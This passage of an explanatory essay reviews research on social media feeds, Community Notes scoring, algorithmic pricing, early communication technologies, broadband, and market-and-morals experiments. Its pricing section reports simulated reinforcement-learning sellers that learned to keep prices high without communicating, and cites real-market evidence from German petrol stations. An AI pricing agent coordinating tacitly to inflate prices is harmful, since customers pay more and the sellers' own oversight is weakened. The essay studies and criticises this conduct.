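Only two of the feeds had a significant effect on hostility on their own: the one that added news and the one that moved constructive posts up and outrage down. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, since politicians and journalists would have less reason to write hostile posts. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with an extension on individual computers.

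Broader changes to feeds have not reduced hostility. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users also saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes didn't measurably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect hostility between parties. People who switched to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, perhaps because people kept following accounts it had introduced them to. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based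 on profiling users, but these results suggest that offering this option alone will have little effect.

### Leaving a platform

People might treat each other better if they left social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on leaving. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered some participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the others $25 to stay off it for one week.

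Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations more among people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks than among those who stayed off for one. The difference for Instagram was 0.041, which could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. People moved most of their former Facebook time, and all of their former Instagram time, to other phone apps. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when people replace social media with each other's company.

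The evidence on hostility is mixed. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which French users were paid to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. They became slightly happier and less informed, but no less polarised. The paper also summarises earlier experiments, in which leaving Facebook made Americans less polarised in 2018 but made people in Bosnia and Herzegovina more polarised against other ethnic groups in 2019.

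The Bosnian experiment took place around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. People who stayed on Facebook may have seen members of other groups express regret, while those who left may have talked mainly with their own group. If so, Facebook gave people contact with other groups that they lacked elsewhere.

All these experiments removed individuals from platforms that their friends still used. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked college students how much they would value everyone leaving together. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports that students who used TikTok valued four weeks of it at $55 on average if others kept using it. But the same users would have paid $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus. Including students who didn't use it raised the figure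 to $43.

The students are in a social dilemma. The most common reason they gave for staying on TikTok was fear of missing out. A student who quits alone misses out, so only a collective decision solves the problem. Australia made such a decision for children in December 2025, when it began requiring major platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts.

### Notes that need support from both sides

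A platform can also reward content that people who usually disagree with each other approve of. X does this with Community Notes, which are short corrections or explanations that users write for misleading posts. Other users rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly if its score reaches 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

The score is not an average. A program tries to predict every rating with this equation:

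rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains the parts. The general mean reflects how readily people rate notes helpful, and the rater term reflects how lenient one person is. The viewpoints are positions on a line, which the program infers from who tends to agree with whom. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the program predicts a better rating. The note term measures support that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

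Suppose the general mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (so their terms are zero), and they form two camps with viewpoints of −1 and +1. If everyone in both camps rates a note helpful, 0.2 plus the note term must equal 1, so the note term is 0.8. If the left camp (−1) rates it helpful and the right camp (+1) does not, the equations are:

- left camp: 0.2 + note term − note's viewpoint = 1
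- right camp: 0.2 + note term + note's viewpoint = 0

Adding them gives a note term of 0.3, which is too low.

If only the left camp rates the note, many combinations of note term and viewpoint values fit the ratings. The program chooses between them by penalising large values, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) explains that it penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. The program therefore attributes most of the support to viewpoint and gives the note term a value of about 0.13.

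| Left camp | Right camp | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Does X show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say helpful | All say helpful | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| All say helpful | All say not helpful | −0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| All say helpful | Nobody rates it | −0.67 | 0.13 | No |

The note in the last row would still fail with thousands more votes from the left camp. *Needs More Ratings* points out that an extra favourable rating from a like-minded user can even lower a note's score, because it is further evidence that the support comes from one side.

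The system seems to do what its designers intended. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that the note term separated published notes from rejected ones, while a note's position on the main line of disagreement did not. But it identified a second line of disagreement, which X's standard model leaves out. As a result, agreement among people on the same side of that second line could look like agreement between opponents.

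According to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), the model treats new raters as neutral until they have rated enough notes. A group could try to exploit this weakness by opening new accounts to support its own notes.

Requiring agreement also keeps many notes hidden. *Needs More Ratings* reports that, of about 3 million notes, nearly 530,000 passed every other test in the main model but scored below 0.4. Some are presumably partisan attacks, but others may be accurate corrections that one side dislikes.

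Notes reduce reposting, but they often appear late. Saveski, who also worked on the reranking experiment, and three other researchers estimated in 2025 that reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposts came before the note.

X began letting AI programs write notes in July 2025, though people still decide which notes appear by rating them. The programs could produce drafts sooner, and they could learn from the ratings which wording both sides accept, much as the Habermas Machine does. But the notes that stay hidden already exist and lack only support from both sides. If AI programs also did the rating, a high score would no longer show that people who disagree could both accept the note.

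### How pricing programs stop competing

Sellers also face a social dilemma, but customers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day if both charge a low price and €150 if both charge a high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns €200 and the other €40. On any single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

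But the stations compete every day. If a rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price for the next three days, the station that cut first gains €50 on the first day and loses €150 over the following three. Both may then keep prices high, just as conditional cooperators keep contributing to a shared pot, though here the drivers who pay the higher prices have no say.

Managers who agreed on such a plan would be running an illegal cartel. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether software could reach the same result without an agreement. They simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given recent prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates with the profit it earns.

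The pricing programs could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profits, but their prices settled above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) reports that when one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly returned to higher prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated the simulation and confirmed the high prices but not the explanation. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the most profitable way of undercutting would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, and prices stayed high because the programs never tried it. Coordination fell by 80% when the researchers paired programs that had trained with different partners.

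These results come from simulations, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, gives reasons to doubt that they would hold in real markets. Programs that try enough random prices do not collude, collusion can break down when programs move from their training environment to a market, and there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. More competitors also reduce collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an earlier review, describes a similar simulation in which profits fell quickly as the number of sellers rose, though they stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten.

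### German petrol stations

The best-known real-market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied places with only two competing stations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises their finding that profit margins rose when both stations adopted the software but not when only one did. The 2020 version of their paper put the increase at 28%.

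*Learning to Charge More* (2025) found that stations with no local competitor did not gain from the pricing software. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped these stations too, so the result suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition.

The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues had no list of stations that used the software. They inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so they probably misclassified some. They also could not see how the programs worked, so the results don't show whether the programs learned to avoid competing, as Calvano's did.

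Research on other markets makes the German result more believable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites evidence that sellers on Amazon use pricing software in ways consistent with unspoken collusion. It also cites a finding that all sellers charge more when some can change their prices faster than others. A customer may therefore pay more even at a shop without advanced software.

### What the law forbids

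Under competition law, high prices generally count as collusion only if sellers agreed to them. *Learning to Charge More* notes that the American cases over pricing algorithms have involved such an agreement. In one case, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. If two programs separately learn to charge high prices, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

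Some recent laws make it easier to act against shared pricing software. Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans pressuring others to adopt such an algorithm's recommended prices. In late 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices between them. Neither law clearly covers two petrol stations whose separate programs learn from each other's public prices.

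Some economists want regulators to look for programs that punish price cuts. That approach would miss programs like those in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, which kept prices high without an effective threat of retaliation. High prices cost drivers the same amount whether or not the software retaliates, so regulators could instead test what a program charges against many different competitors.

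### Who has a reason to choose the better objective

Piccardi's extension made people warmer or colder towards their opponents depending on which posts it moved. If technology amplifies human intentions, as Toyama argues, the intentions that matter most are those of whoever sets the objective, and a feed's users usually don't set it.

Social media companies may be able to make their feeds gentler without losing much user time. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the altered feeds reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X. However, one version of the feed, which showed posts chosen to appeal to both parties, reduced time on X.

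Yet a company also has little to gain. If its feed makes voters slightly less hostile, the whole country benefits, including people who never use the platform. Advertisers don't pay for this externality. Even a drop of 22 seconds per user each day could noticeably reduce advertising for a company with billions of users. Modest pressure from regulators or the public might still change the decision, because companies would give up little.

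Community Notes has spread partly because it suits companies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, adopted X's system in 2025 as it ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. Volunteers cost less than professionals, and a company that publishes only notes that both sides accept is harder to accuse of bias. Neither company has applied that standard to its main feed, where it would affect far more of what people see.

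Pricing software is a harder case because the extra money drivers pay is the sellers' profit. A station owner whose program keeps margins high has no commercial reason to replace it, and may not know why it works. Drivers could use their own AI agents to compare prices and find the cheapest station. That would make undercutting more profitable, but a rival's program would detect the price cut within minutes and could match it before many drivers arrived.

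## What earlier technologies and markets did to cooperation

Feed-ranking and pricing software are only a few decades old. Markets and the telegraph are much older, so there has been time to see whether they made people more cooperative, as enthusiasts hoped, or more selfish, as critics feared.

### Hopes for the telegraph and the internet

In August 1858, Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged messages through the first telegraph cable under the Atlantic. The Queen's 98 words took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, according to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*, but a letter would have taken about twelve days. In his reply, which The Spectator printed, Buchanan hoped the cable would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship". He also wanted the Christian nations to declare it permanently neutral, so that messages could pass even in wartime.

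The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one opened only in 1866. Britain and the United States stayed at peace, but they had already been at peace since 1815. The hope that cables would be neutral failed in 1914, when Britain entered the First World War and, as one of its first acts, cut Germany's Atlantic cables. In 1917, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, which helped bring the Americans into the war.

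The internet raised similar hopes. Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told governments to leave the internet alone. Nobody could use physical force online, so he expected order to come from ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good. He thought the Golden Rule was the one law all online cultures would accept, and hoped they would build a civilisation "more humane and fair" than governments had.

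Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Laboratory, was just as hopeful. He wrote in *Being Global* that worldwide access would bring "global understanding and peace". He also predicted that in twenty years, children who could explore other countries with a click would not know what nationalism was.

*New media and the end of nationalism* (Kluver, 2001) compared that prediction with what happened after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001. CNN's online forum about China jumped from about 20 posts a day to more than 3,600. Many of the posts repeated stereotypes, and one called for bombing China. Articles on a Chinese forum had titles such as "Never Bully the Chinese People".

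A single quarrel is weak evidence, and people who post during a crisis are probably angrier than those who don't. But Chinese users also got round the censors by reposting foreign news under new headlines, so the internet did give people access to foreign views, as the optimists had promised. Some used it to pass on the most provocative ones. Kluver points out that users could choose to see only what already interested them, and their opinions largely followed the broadcast news.

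Free riding undermined Barlow's hope that good behaviour would need no enforcement. A spammer can send a million emails for almost nothing, while each recipient loses a few seconds. Filters have done more than the Golden Rule to control spam. Wikipedia supports Barlow's hope better, since volunteers built a huge encyclopedia without pay, but it also has detailed rules and administrators who can block vandals.

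### Fifty projects in India

Toyama's claim that technology amplifies what is already there rests largely on his work in India. He spent more than five years there and oversaw or took part in more than 50 projects that used digital technology to help poorer communities. He told Hindi that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no real-world impact. He blames this on poor education, dysfunctional or corrupt organisations, and leaders who didn't care about the people they served.

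Classroom computers helped only in schools that already had conscientious administrators, good teachers and reliable power, according to strategy+business. In villages with easy access to a computer, young men mostly used it for games, films and pornography, according to Toyama's account in LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty* (2010).

Digital Green was one of the few successes. It teaches smallholder farmers better methods through locally recorded how-to videos. In a *Boston Review* essay, excerpted on his blog as the Jester (2010), Toyama writes that it is ten times more cost-effective than traditional farm advice at persuading farmers to adopt good practices. It needs people to organise the villagers, produce the videos and train the instructors. Digital Green could easily buy more cameras, but the number of organisations that already gave farmers good advice limited its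 spread.

The videos multiply an organisation's existing ability to persuade farmers. A good organisation that could persuade 20 farmers on its budget might persuade 200 with the videos, but they wouldn't help an organisation that persuades nobody. This fits amplification well, though a tenfold gain is also a strong argument for using technology where the conditions are right.

Toyama helped run these projects, chose which ones to write about and judged whether they had worked. A few clear failures are enough to refute the belief that a well-designed device will succeed anywhere, but cases like these can't establish how often technology fails for human reasons, or whether spending the same money on teachers or roads would have achieved more.

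The projects Toyama describes are even weaker evidence that technology magnifies selfishness. He reports that most had no real effect in either direction. If technology reliably magnified corruption and indifference, badly run schools and offices should have become worse when the computers arrived.

Toyama's definition of social entrepreneurs may also affect his conclusions. Benetech's *Geek Heresy* (2016), a review of his book of the same name, objects that he treats them as people out for profit. Yet most of the people he holds up as good examples, such as the founder of Ashesi University in Ghana, are generally called social entrepreneurs.

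Pedro Ferreira, a reader of Toyama's blog, pointed out that where a militia rules, a new tool might strengthen either the militia or the people it oppresses, and so change who has power. *Affirmative Action Engineering*, a reply in Boston Review, makes the related point that mobile phones help farmers who already have water, fertile soil and safe roads and lack only market information. On this view, technology can do more than magnify what already exists, because it sometimes supplies the one thing that was missing.

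### Broadband and civic life

The uneven arrival of broadband gives better evidence than a collection of projects because it allows a fair comparison. In Britain, home connection speeds fell quickly with distance from the local telephone exchange, so a household near the exchange could get fast internet while one a mile or two away could not. This difference had little to do with how public-spirited either household was.

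Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband internet and social capital*, combined maps of the network with surveys that followed people from 1997 to 2017. They found that access to fast internet caused a significant decline in civic and political engagement.

The method assumes that people near exchanges would otherwise have changed in the same way as people further out. This is plausible but hard to prove, because exchanges tend to be in town centres, which may have changed for other reasons. Following the same people over time makes lasting differences between neighbourhoods matter less.

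A technology can reduce cooperation without making anyone more selfish. If someone stops going to club meetings because there is more to do at home, the club loses a member, even though she may care about her neighbours as much as before. This looks more like displacement than amplification, in which people who were already active would become more so.

### Gentle commerce and its critics

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether markets improve people or corrupt them. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce softens manners, an idea historians call gentle commerce. Adam Smith also expected markets to civilise people, while Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected them to alienate people and make them dishonest (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023, *Competition and moral behavior*).

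Markets could plausibly either strengthen or weaken people's concern for others. A shopkeeper who needs strangers to come back has good reason to treat them honestly, and honesty may become a habit. But if the shop across the road sells cheaper shirts sewn by children, she loses customers by refusing to stock them.

The best evidence for gentle commerce comes from Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. They ran experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. One experiment was the dictator game, with a day's local wage at stake. They measured involvement in markets by the share of calories a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. Population averages ranged from 0% among the Hadza to 100% in Missouri and Accra.

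In the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum of money to give a stranger, people in more market-based communities gave more. Average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% of the money across communities. After allowing for differences such as age, education and income, a community that bought all its food would give about 17 percentage points more than one that bought none. Income and wealth made no clear difference, so the pattern isn't simply that richer people could afford to be generous. Fear of punishment doesn't explain it either, because nobody could punish a player for giving little.

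Henrich and colleagues think that trade spread together with norms of fairness towards strangers, which people came to hold as their own. But the evidence is a correlation, so societies that already treated strangers fairly may have found it easier to trade. There were also exceptions, such as the Au of Papua New Guinea, who bought about 1% of their calories and still made relatively high offers in the economic games.

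A low offer in this game doesn't show that someone is selfish in daily life. The Hadza live in camps of about 40 people and have little reason to develop rules for sharing cash with anonymous strangers. Markets may extend fairness to more people without making anyone kinder to friends and family.

### The price of a mouse

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) seemed to show the opposite. Some participants chose alone between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died anyway, and the researchers looked after the ones that participants saved.

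When people decided alone, 46% took the €10. In the market, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) reports that they compared the result to shoppers who object to child labour or cruelty to animals but still look for the cheapest clothes and food. But *Markets Tempt* quotes their finding that 22% of traders never made a deal, and that 27% of people deciding alone in a related test refused even €50.

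However, the traders had ten rounds, while the people who decided alone had one chance. A seller who refused nine times and gave in once counted as willing to let the mouse die. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of trading from the effect of having repeated chances. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many were willing to take 10 francs or less at least once.

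| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Having ten rounds instead of one did raise the figures, partly because of how the researchers counted. When Bartling and colleagues classified people by their median choice instead, the ten-round figures fell to about 57% both with and without a market. That is still higher than the 41% for one round, so repetition seems to have had some real effect. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel entitled to behave worse in another.

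Bartling and colleagues leave open the possibility that markets can harm morals. Any single experiment could mislead, so Huber and colleagues had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If we compared a randomly chosen person facing competition with one who wasn't, the person facing competition would behave less morally about 52% of the time.

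The effect also varied widely between designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three in ten reasonable designs. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest showed no clear effect.

The evidence doesn't support the premise that economic competition makes people much more selfish, at least over the course of an experiment. Competition can still do harm through the kind of selection Hendrycks fears, because an honest shopkeeper may go bankrupt even if no one's values change.

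Who is affected also matters, because fairness learned through trade may not extend to outsiders. A trader might one day deal with someone like the stranger in Henrich's dictator game, whereas the mouse and the leprosy patient had no part in the bargain.

### Technology that can act for people

AI can supply some of the skill its users lack, as HAILEY did for people who struggled to write kind replies. The telegraph, by contrast, only carried what people wrote, and Digital Green's videos needed instructors. A farmer with no good advice service nearby could ask an AI system about a diseased crop and get an answer in her own language. Toyama's evidence that technology does little for people who lack skills or teaching may therefore apply less to AI.

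Toyama's point about intentions applies better to AI. A corrupt official with a capable AI assistant is still corrupt, and may become more effective. Toyama also told Hindi that people lose something when ChatGPT writes first drafts they ought to write themselves, a different worry from amplification.

The broadband result probably applies most directly to AI, since AI only has to take up people's time to have a similar effect. ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks had slightly more contact with others, which is consistent with this. But an AI agent that handles someone's paperwork could leave her more time for a local club, if she chooses to spend it there.

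AI could change markets more than earlier technology did. If people learn fairness by dealing with strangers, they may learn less when AI agents trade for them. They would also have fewer chances to refuse a deal. More than a fifth of the traders in Falk and Szech's experiment never made a deal at any price, but an agent told only to get the best price has no instruction to refuse one.

The experiments by Bartling and colleagues suggest that AI agents might help people keep to their values. If people give in partly because they face the same temptation repeatedly, they might give in less if they set an agent a firm rule once, such as never to buy from a supplier that uses child labour, than if they approve each purchase themselves. The rule would have to be explicit, because people in the die-rolling experiments cheated far more when they could give a program a vague goal.
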